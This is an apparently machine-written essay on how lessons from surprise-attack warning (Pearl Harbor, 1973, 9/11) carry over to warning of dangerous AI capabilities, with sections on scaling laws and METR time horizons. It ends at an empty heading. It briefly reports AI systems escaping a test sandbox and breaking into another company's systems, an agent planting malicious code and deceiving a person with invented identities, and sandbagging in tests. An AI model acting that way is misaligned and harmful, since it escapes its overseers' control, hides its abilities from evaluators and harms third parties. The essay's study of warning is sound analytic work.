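# How warning of dangerous AI capabilities differs from warning of surprise attack

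## What the study of surprise attack found, and what counts as a dangerous AI capability

Warning is the part of intelligence work that tells a government about a danger early enough for the government to act. The field grew out of military disasters in which states were unready for attack despite having spies, codebreakers and watchful diplomats. From the 1940s onwards, intelligence officers and scholars tried to explain why. They mostly studied military attacks, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973.

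Artificial intelligence raises a newer but similar problem. AI systems gain abilities as companies train larger and better versions of them, and some of those abilities could help people do harm on a large scale. Governments and companies want warning before that happens. AI development differs from preparation for a military attack. Much of it takes place in public, researchers can plot much of it on a curve, often no enemy is trying to hide it, and the people best placed to see danger coming work for the companies that build the systems. Whether these differences make warning easier depends partly on why it failed before past surprise attacks, and scholars have never quite agreed about that.

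### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. American officials expected war with Japan but did not expect it to begin in Hawaii. In October, Army and Navy planners had disagreed about when Japan would act, but neither group saw any special threat to Pearl Harbor.

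The most influential explanation came from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Her *Pearl Harbor* (1962) found that several government agencies had held pieces of the evidence, but nobody at the centre had put them together. Some pieces were lost among reports that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucratic friction slowed others, and security rules kept others from people who could have used them.

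Wohlstetter described this with two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to the coming action, or to an adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence around it, much of which points the wrong way. She added in a 1965 essay on Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missile crisis (excerpted at length by the business consultancy SKMurphy, 2018) that a wealth of information may make the signal harder to hear, above all for someone listening for a different one. This is easy to forget after an attack, she explained, because people's memory of the noise fades fastest and the true signals stand out, much as clues do for a reader who started a detective story at the last page.

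A historian who starts from a surprise attack and works backwards will nearly always find evidence that it was coming, so finding such evidence does not prove that anyone could have interpreted it correctly at the time. Wohlstetter concluded that no source, however good, will provide certainty, and that plans have to work without it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, wrote the foreword to her book and moved the emphasis from evidence to organisation. In a passage that SKMurphy also reprints, he wrote that surprise, when it happens to a government, tends to be "a complicated, diffuse, bureaucratic thing". His examples are mundane. Superiors define a responsibility so loosely that nobody acts. An agency holds intelligence too sensitive to give to those who need it. An alarm goes off so often that somebody disconnects it, or a watchman knows he will be scolded if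 he wakes a senior officer for nothing. Many people wait to act until they are sure, and by then it is usually too late.

Schelling also thought that the American government of 1941 had been unusually expectant, but had expected the wrong thing. He argued that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not studied looks strange and therefore seems unlikely, so they do not study it seriously. This problem is different from noise, because a clearer signal does little to help an analyst who has not considered what it might indicate. CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* traces a similar difficulty to national stereotypes. An analyst who has consciously rejected parts of a stereotype about the Japanese can unknowingly absorb them again by accepting the opinion of an expert who still believes them.

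### Indicators, and two kinds of warning

Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, traces the idea that warning should be its own discipline to Pearl Harbor. The specialised practice came a few years later. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987) after thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, dates it to the first crises of the Cold War, especially the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49. Small groups of analysts began to compile the first indicator lists, which set out the kinds of activity that might precede a foreign state's attack.

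An indicator is a development to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. "The army recalls its reservists" might be on a list of indicators, and a report that reservists are arriving at their barracks would be an indication. Grabo thought "indication" was well chosen because in ordinary speech it means a symptom or suggestion rather than a certainty. The North Korean attack of June 1950 caught the American agencies largely by surprise and led them to formalize their warning efforts. Within weeks an interagency group, soon called the Watch Committee, was meeting every week. It lasted for 25 years and had a full-time research staff for most of that time.

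Such a list is useful because analysts decide what would count as evidence before it arrives, when they are less tempted to explain it away. But the list includes only what its makers thought of, which is the weakness Schelling had identified.

Indicators can support two kinds of warning, usually called strategic and tactical. Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as notice of a specific incident: who will act, against what target, when, where and by what means. It defines strategic warning as notice of a change in the level or character of a threat, early enough for policymakers to reconsider how ready they are. Strategic warning rests on inference and describes the danger only in general terms. In 1941, it would have been the judgement that Japan was preparing for war with the United States and that forces across the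 Pacific should prepare too. Tactical warning would have been the news that carriers were about to strike Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning.

Strategic and tactical warning affect each other. A government that takes a strategic warning seriously is more likely to pay for the means to detect a particular attack. Grabo observed that without a strategic warning, a government may not direct its intelligence collectors to look for an attack, and may ignore or misread a tactical warning that does arrive. She believed the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if it had used all its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese task force.

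Davis concluded that defenders can reduce tactical surprise but cannot abolish it, because attackers also learn from past attempts and small deceptions or innovations in method are enough to defeat a watch. He therefore wanted governments to judge warning by how much damage it prevents rather than by how well it predicts. He compared this to a householder who fits good lights, locks and an alarm without knowing when a burglar will come, or whether one will come at all, even though others in the household may ridicule the expense.

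Practitioners do not use "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" consistently. Grabo divided them by time. Warning is tactical if an attack is under way or the forces are already in motion or beyond recall, and strategic if there is still time for countermeasures. Proctor found the usage across American agencies so contradictory that he proposed dropping both terms. His complaint is fair, but Davis's version of the distinction is worth keeping for dangers other than war, because general notice that a danger is growing differs from specific notice of an event even when no military forces are involved.

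### Why warnings fail

Wohlstetter attributes most of the difficulty to the evidence, while the political scientist Richard Betts attributes it to the people who receive the evidence. *Surprise Attack* (Betts 1982) compared the surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century and argued that they happened because political leaders did not believe the warnings they received, not because intelligence services had failed to warn them. In the most striking case, Stalin had abundant warning of German designs on the Soviet Union but believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that Berlin might find provocative. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) had already made the general claim that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

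Their disbelief is not necessarily stupid, because a forecast of peace is correct on most days, and leaders learn this from experience. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He said he had been wrong only twice.

False alarms make later warnings harder to believe. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did that October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with the intelligence officers whose judgement he had challenged. In October he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues. Even a correct warning can later look false, because an attacker who sees that he has lost surprise may call off the attack.

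The disagreement between Wohlstetter and Betts matters because their explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is confused evidence, pooling information across agencies, employing more analysts and keeping better lists of indicators should help. If the problem is disbelief, more evidence will do little, and the effort should go into deciding beforehand what leaders will do when they are only half convinced. Betts expected little from reorganisation in any case. He pointed to two opposite mistakes, and a rule against either would have encouraged the other. In October 1973 officials discounted raw warning indicators because these contradicted finished assessments, whereas a US Senate committee blamed the failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly on a preference for the latest raw data over refined analysis.

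Wohlstetter's point about hindsight somewhat weakens Betts's argument. It is easy to call the warnings ample once you know which reports were true, and a set of cases limited to attacks that happened leaves out the leaders who dismissed similar warnings and were right. Stalin's case is harder to explain this way, because he had a policy reason to reject the warnings however many he received.

The two explanations are compatible in some respects. Wohlstetter wrote in 1965 that the problem of warning could not be separated from the problem of decision, and Grabo held that a warning is useless while it exists only in an analyst's mind. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) combines the two accounts by judging a warning on three scales: whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the message travelled through the organisation, and whether decision-makers were receptive. Ikani applied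 the scales to Britain before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States during Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union before the annexation of Crimea, and found that performance often differed a good deal between scales. On this reading, Wohlstetter and Betts describe failures at different stages of the same process, and which stage failed has to be established case by case.

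Michael Handel, who had studied the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, was more pessimistic than either. He concluded that a better understanding of surprise had contributed almost nothing to accurate and timely warning in practice, and had mainly helped explain why surprise is nearly always unavoidable. The view still has opponents. *Strategic Surprise*, a reply by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) to the historian Azar Gat, rejects the idea that surprise is almost inevitable and focuses on proposals for preventing it, mainly through better-prepared intelligence services.

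Some reasons for pessimism apply only when there is an attacker, who hides his plans and changes his methods. But ambiguous evidence, overworked leaders and the memory of past false alarms could be problems with any danger, including one that nobody intends.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

Research on strategic surprise had already begun to consider events other than military attacks. Betts defined strategic surprise as a victim's failure to appreciate whether, when, where or how an adversary will strike. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* cites this definition but also considers the Iranian revolution of 1979, which wrecked American strategy in the Persian Gulf without any attack on the United States. Scholars often describe such cases as intelligence failures, meaning mismatches between the estimates and what later information revealed. An unexpected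 ability in an AI system could surprise a government in this broader sense before anyone had used it to do harm.

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable large-scale harm. Suppose a system can find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a city's water supply and write a program to exploit it. That system has a dangerous capability, even if its users have only asked it to help the software's owners repair such flaws. How likely the system is to misuse this ability on its own is a separate question.

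An attack has a perpetrator, a target and a time. A capability is closer to a standing condition, because once a system has it, people with access to the system may use it many times or never. Davis's two terms still apply. A report that AI systems in general are getting better at breaking into computer networks is strategic warning, while a report that a particular group will use a particular system against a particular hospital next week is tactical warning.

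Frontier developers, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI systems. Training means adjusting a system automatically, using very large amounts of data, until it performs well. Because engineers do not program each skill individually, even the developer has to find out what its system can do.

It does this largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. A typical test of hacking skill simulates a real intrusion. The testers set up an isolated computer network, plant a weakness in it, instruct the system to obtain a protected file, and count how many attempts succeed. Success is good evidence that the system has that skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, since different instructions or better tools might have led to success.

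A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a system. A company might say that once a system can guide someone with only basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, the company will block such requests and protect the system against theft before releasing it. Evaluations test whether a system has reached that level.

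A threshold of this kind is partly like an entry on an indicator list. The developer decides in advance what to look for and treats a test result that shows the ability as the indication. But an army recalls its reservists before it attacks, whereas a system that crosses a threshold already has the dangerous ability. A developer that wants advance notice therefore has to set easier tests below the threshold and treat success on those as the warning. Thresholds, like indicator lists, can also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. A developer that has never thought of a particular danger will have no threshold for it and probably no test that could reveal it.

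## How to tell whether a warning lesson carries over

Each lesson from the study of surprise attack responds to some mechanism that caused the people on watch to fail. Whether the lesson carries over to AI development depends on whether the same mechanism operates there, not on how alike the two settings look. For example, a capability threshold resembles an entry on an indicator list, but that resemblance is a poor reason to apply lessons about indicator lists to thresholds.

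Schelling's disconnected alarm passes this test because it applies equally to false alarms about bombers and about worrying test results. Other lessons fail, including one from CBS News. Its article *What links Israel's Oct. 7 and America's Pearl Harbor and 9/11 disasters?* identifies a common thread between Pearl Harbor, al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11) and the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which is that the stronger side failed to see that the weaker one was not deterred. That lesson is about misreading an enemy's resolve, and a developer wondering what its next system will be able to do has no enemy to misread. The lesson would apply if the question were whether a rival state might use such a system.

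### What an attacker adds

Many of the best-known lessons depend on features that are present only because somebody is planning an attack.

| Feature of a surprise attack | Difficulty it causes | Lesson drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adversary chooses the time | When analysts look for a decision to attack, there may not be one yet, and the attacker can change the date later | Watch for preparations and do not wait for proof of a decision |
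| The adversary adapts to the watcher | Indicators that worked last time stop working | Keep revising the indicators, and expect the next attack to look different |
| The adversary conceals | True evidence is missing and some of the remaining evidence is false | Distrust reassuring evidence and compare independent sources |
| The watcher stands outside the threat | Analysts have to infer a plan from fragments, which several agencies may hold | Pool the fragments and recruit sources on the inside |
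| The attack has a single date | A general warning gives no day on which to act, and after that day it is too late | Prepare on strategic warning, because tactical warning may never come |

Pearl Harbor shows how much the possibility of warning depends on the date considered. Admiral Yamamoto began contingency planning for the raid in January 1941, but the Japanese General Staff resisted the plan until October. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* points out that before then the United States could not have known Japan would strike there, because Japan's own leaders had not decided to.

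9/11 is the clearer example of how hard it is to predict a single date. On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". Outlook India's *25 Years After 9/11, Are The Same Intelligence Lessons Still Being Learnt?* notes that the briefing gave no date, target or precise method. Bush therefore had strategic warning without tactical warning.

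An adversary's adaptation is harder to isolate. According to The Contrarian's *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise*, governments repair the weaknesses they understand while the next adversary looks for another way in. Israel had studied the surprise of 1973 for fifty years when Hamas surprised it in 2023. But Israeli intelligence also repeated its mistake of judging that its enemy would not choose war.

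The table leaves out causes of surprise that need no attacker. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) take four causes of strategic surprise from earlier reviews. The first is denial and deception, which they call the easiest way to achieve surprise. Russia, for example, disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises. The second is assumptions that lead observers to dismiss evidence. Before the 1968 Tet Offensive, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. The other two are leaders' preoccupation with current events and bureaucratic obstacles to combining and delivering information. Only deception requires an enemy, so the lessons about the other three causes are good candidates to carry over to AI.

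### The argument that AI is easier to warn of

An optimist can still point out that the table describes a great deal of trouble, and that most of it disappears along with the attacker. The argument has four premises:

1. Progress is public and follows trends. Developers announce results, outsiders give successive systems the same tests, and scores rise along curves that analysts can extend. Nobody has to guess when an enemy will make up his mind.
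2. Nothing conceals it. Nobody plants false evidence about what a system can do, and the system does not hold back in tests.
3. The watchers have direct access to what they watch. An evaluator can run a system through a simulated intrusion hundreds of times. No American analyst in 1941 could ask the Japanese navy for a demonstration.
4. The people who receive the warning can stop the danger. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can withhold the system, restrict it or halt its training. The commanders in Hawaii could not recall the Japanese carriers.

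If all four premises are true, warning consists mostly of measuring carefully and acting on the result. But any of them could be false, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against each one.

The premise about trends would fail if dangerous capabilities regularly arrived that no measured curve had pointed to, or if companies kept their best systems private for so long that the public curve went out of date. A single missed forecast would not refute it. Public evidence can also fail to reach the people who need it. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers.

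The premise about concealment would be false if a system deliberately performed below its ability in a test, which is called sandbagging, or if a state hid its AI programme. Ordinary commercial secrecy is a milder problem because it withholds evidence from outsiders without deceiving them.

Direct access is less useful than it appears if evaluators keep missing abilities that users find later, or if developers lose track of what their systems are doing. The second problem has occurred at least once. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems without human direction.

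It also matters whose access a warning depends on. Before the Iranian revolution of 1979, American, British, French and Israeli intelligence relied on the Shah's own security service to judge how stable his regime was. Bar (2025) observes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* that such a service will never tell foreigners, or even its own leaders, that it has failed at its main task. A government that learns about AI only from the developers would be in a similar position. This is one reason Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want governments to be able to evaluate AI systems for themselves, as they argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*.

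The premise about stopping the danger would fail if developers received a correct warning and carried on anyway, perhaps because they feared a competitor. It would also fail if someone else already had control of the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets other people run and alter their own copies. Zelikow and colleagues consider it obvious that bad actors will strip the safeguards from such copies. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after publishing the weights cannot recall the copies.

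Some of the premises depend on each other. If systems hid their abilities in tests, direct access would mislead evaluators and the published trend would be too low, so concealment could undermine three premises at once. The ability to stop the danger is separate, because it could be absent even if the measurements were perfect. Leaders would then have the warning and not act, which is the failure Betts described.

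### Surprise without an attacker

Technological surprise falls somewhere between a military attack and the optimist's picture of AI. It occurs when a new ability, its timing, or its use is unexpected and upsets plans. Sometimes nobody intends the surprise, and sometimes an enemy is responsible. Bar notes that Japan's leaders, for example, knew about the technology behind the atomic bomb but thought it infeasible and did not expect the Americans to build and use one.

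Langan Riekhof and Lin reserve the term "strategic technological surprise" for developments that unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. They divide these surprises into six categories:

- A discovery is revolutionary in itself. Prions, identified in 1982, contradicted the dominant view that infection required DNA or RNA, and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety.
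- An expected technology arrives at an unexpected time, as the Soviet atomic bomb did in 1949.
- People find a new use for a technology designed for something else.
- A technology spreads faster than norms and standards can adjust. Facebook went from a network for college students to a global source of news in about a decade.
- Effects appear much later in another field. Asbestos had many industrial uses before researchers discovered that it causes cancer.
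- Several technologies combine. The internet reached ordinary people only once there were personal computers and smartphones to connect to it.

They contrast all this with military surprise, which has usually had a perpetrator with a purpose. They argue that a technology may change so much that the actors matter less than the impact, and that such disruptions can happen "without human intention or direct involvement at all". Their examples show a lack of intention better than a lack of involvement. Nobody intended asbestos to cause an epidemic of disease, but many people mined and sold it.

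The definition has a weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges. Whether a surprise counts as strategic depends on how policymakers react, which the paper calls a somewhat discretionary decision, so a dangerous capability that officials wrongly ignored might never qualify. A better test for warning is whether the development upset plans, or would have upset them if anyone had been paying attention.

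A public trend also can't warn of every category of surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin think open science has made the emergence of a technology less likely to surprise anyone, and that unplanned uses and longer-term effects may now be the greater risk. A curve might show when AI systems will become much better at programming, but not what somebody will do with that skill.

Bruce Pease, a former US intelligence analyst, predicted in an older essay for The Cipher Brief that AI would cause repeated strategic surprises, even without an attacker, because people would have difficulty telling the likely from the merely possible. He still thought warning was easier than forecasting, because forecasting requires estimating likelihoods, while warning usually means pointing to vulnerabilities and possibilities.

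### Trying the table on drones and penicillin

Consumer drones are a useful check on the table. Manufacturers developed small, cheap quadcopters for hobbyists and aerial photographers. In recent wars, above all in Ukraine, soldiers have used off-the-shelf models to scout, direct artillery and drop grenades. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that this forced armies to rethink their tactics and electronic defences.

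Before soldiers adopted the drones, none of the features in the table was present. The manufacturers were not timing an attack or hiding the product, and an army could buy one to inspect. The military use still came as a surprise, so warning can be hard even without an attacker. It was probably a surprise because people saw the drones as toys and cameras. This explanation fits well with two mechanisms that don't require an enemy: the tendency Schelling described to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, and what Bar calls the streetlight effect, in which an intelligence service asks for information about the threats it already knows, and the answers strengthen its belief that those are the threats that matter.

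Once a soldier attaches a grenade to the drone, every feature in the table applies again. He chooses when to fly it, hides his position, and can change his methods when the defenders learn to jam the signal. These features belong to the hostile use of an ability and need not be present while the ability develops. The same division makes sense for AI. A hacking skill may grow in public, and a criminal group may then use it in secret on a day it chooses. A lesson could pass the transfer test for the attack even if it fails for the growth of the skill.

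Penicillin is a cleaner case because no hostile use followed. It was discovered in 1928 and came into widespread medical use in the 1940s, so for more than a decade an observer might have seen that use coming. But Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a real breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when scientists first report it, and that many advertised breakthroughs fail independent testing. Such false reports are noise in Wohlstetter's sense, although here no adversary was adding to it. Penicillin is less useful for studying how people respond to a warning, since nobody needed protection from it.

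Warning can be harder when there is no enemy. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* looks at revolutions and economic crises, where American intelligence faced no deception by an adversary but had no single organisation to watch until the main actors began to come together. AI development is easier to watch as long as a few frontier developers train the most capable systems. The uses of those systems are much more scattered, and Zelikow and colleagues doubt that dangerous applications will remain limited to a few companies.

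### A lesson from 9/11 applied to AI

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, applies the history of surprise attack to AI in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). In her account, the signs of 9/11 were visible in the summer of 2001. A memo had flagged people of interest at Arizona flight schools, two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and classified reports pointed to an imminent plot. But she says officials could not assemble these signs into a picture that would prompt action, which is close to Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor.

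Easterly sees similar signs in AI. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to deceive a human. A swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. She proposes a weekly council of company experts and intelligence officials. They would identify "the most dangerous plausible story" behind such signals and ask what the government should do if it were true. One senior White House official would then decide what to do.

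Inferring a hidden plan from scattered signs makes sense only if there is an attacker. The clues of 2001 belonged together because one organisation was preparing one attack, so combining them might have exposed the plan. The two AI incidents involved different companies' systems, and Easterly gives no evidence of a common plan behind them. Comparing them could still reveal a shared technical cause or a rising rate of failures, but officials would need to count incidents and compare them with the many occasions when nothing went wrong. Looking for the most dangerous story is a poor way to do this, because an imaginative group can find an alarming story in almost any set of accidents. Inferring a hidden plan would be sound if the systems turned out to be working together, and it is already reasonable in the council's work on foreign programmes.

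Much of her proposal still holds without it. Competing companies hold separate pieces of information, so there is reason to pool that information even when there is no plot. Her argument that institutions discount evidence when acting on it looks costly or alarmist is even stronger, because she supports it with disasters that had no attacker: the Challenger shuttle explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

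The same attacks can also support the opposite advice. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that warnings of AI doom repeat the mistake. People can focus their limited attention on the wrong danger whether or not they face an enemy, so this could happen with AI too. But his lesson applies only if AI is the wrong danger, and the history of 9/11 cannot establish that.

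## What public trends in AI progress can forecast

Much AI progress is public and follows trends, as the optimist's first premise holds, but how much warning a trend gives depends on what it measures and how steady it has been.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, over and over, and researchers call its average error at this the loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. As long as neither training text nor computing power was in short supply, it followed a power law:

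L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, and N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. The researchers fitted the constant N_c and the exponent α to their results. They put α at about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They found similar laws for the amount of training text and the amount of computing power.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a fuller version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

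L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The fit implied that developers had been building models too large for the text they used. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on far more text than usual. It outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power.

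A developer could use these scaling laws to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. The laws are much less useful for warning of dangerous capabilities. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next fragment, averaged over a text. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9, roughly the effect of doubling the parameters, means that this probability typically rises from 13.5% to 15%. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the model can now break into a bank's network.

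Scaling laws also describe only the first stage of training, so they are now of little use for forecasting abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results, usually on problems that a computer can check.

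### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted trend in AI abilities comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a system by its time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and is used as the measure of its difficulty.

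METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works in practice. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. It then runs the AI system on each task six times, with suitable tools, and reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written:

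P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter t at which P is 0.8.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about five hours. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster, so it does not mean that a system can work alone for five hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on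 the rest.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar that does not address reliability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An employer would care more about the 80% figure. The 50% figure may be the better guide to misuse, because a criminal whose break-in fails half the time can often try again. But retrying helps only with tasks on which the system sometimes succeeds, and for GPT-5 those were about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

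Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a broader complaint: the tasks are unrealistic, and the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point and reports that systems do worse on messier tasks. I take both criticisms

 to count against the horizon as a measure of office work more than against the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, each horizon would be twice too long but the doubling time would not change. It would change if the error grew with the length of the task. That could be happening, because METR more often has to guess the human times for long tasks, as Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, acknowledges. She now works there.

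The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Soon afterwards the systems began to outgrow the test. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. With a doubling every 89 days, that range covers nearly eleven months of progress. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds that the model was slightly above the trend at 50% success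 but on or slightly below it at 80%. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then built harder tests and published its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend had therefore continued, at least on tasks that a computer can mark.

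### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, so that analysts can compare systems tested on different ones. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a system that does well on hard benchmarks receives a high score even if nobody ran it on the easy ones. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

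On Epoch's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a November 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch's estimate of the pace since late 2024 as 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

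The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, because both measures are weighted towards tasks with clear right answers.

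One company's trend line can look quite different from the whole industry's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That calculation includes unreleased models, which the public cannot plot. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in public data was the company catching up with its competitors.

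### From five hours to a working month

Suppose a government wants to know when AI systems will be able to do software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. METR's January table gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time to a working month | Approximate date |
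| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 980 days | Summer 2028 |

The forecast date depends little on the starting point. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay the forecast date by one or two months, whereas the choice of doubling time moves it by a year and a half.

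The November result best fits the fastest row. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 2.9 doublings. It came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, so the length doubled about every 97 days. At the reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling, two more doublings would reach a working month in about April 2027. The comparison is rough, however, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

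Choosing a row also requires some idea of why progress sped up. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending and developers can no longer expand it as quickly. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, which could speed progress up further. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on how long investors keep paying. METR saw no important obstacle to another twelve months of progress but, as Infobae notes, had little confidence in that conclusion.

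Even a correct forecast gives only the date when AI will reach a general level of skill at software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, so nobody can convert a software horizon into a date when AI could help with biological weapons. The forecast also leaves out who will use the skill, against whom and when. It therefore provides strategic warning with a rough timetable, and a more precise doubling time would not make that warning tactical.

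### How the forecasts have fared

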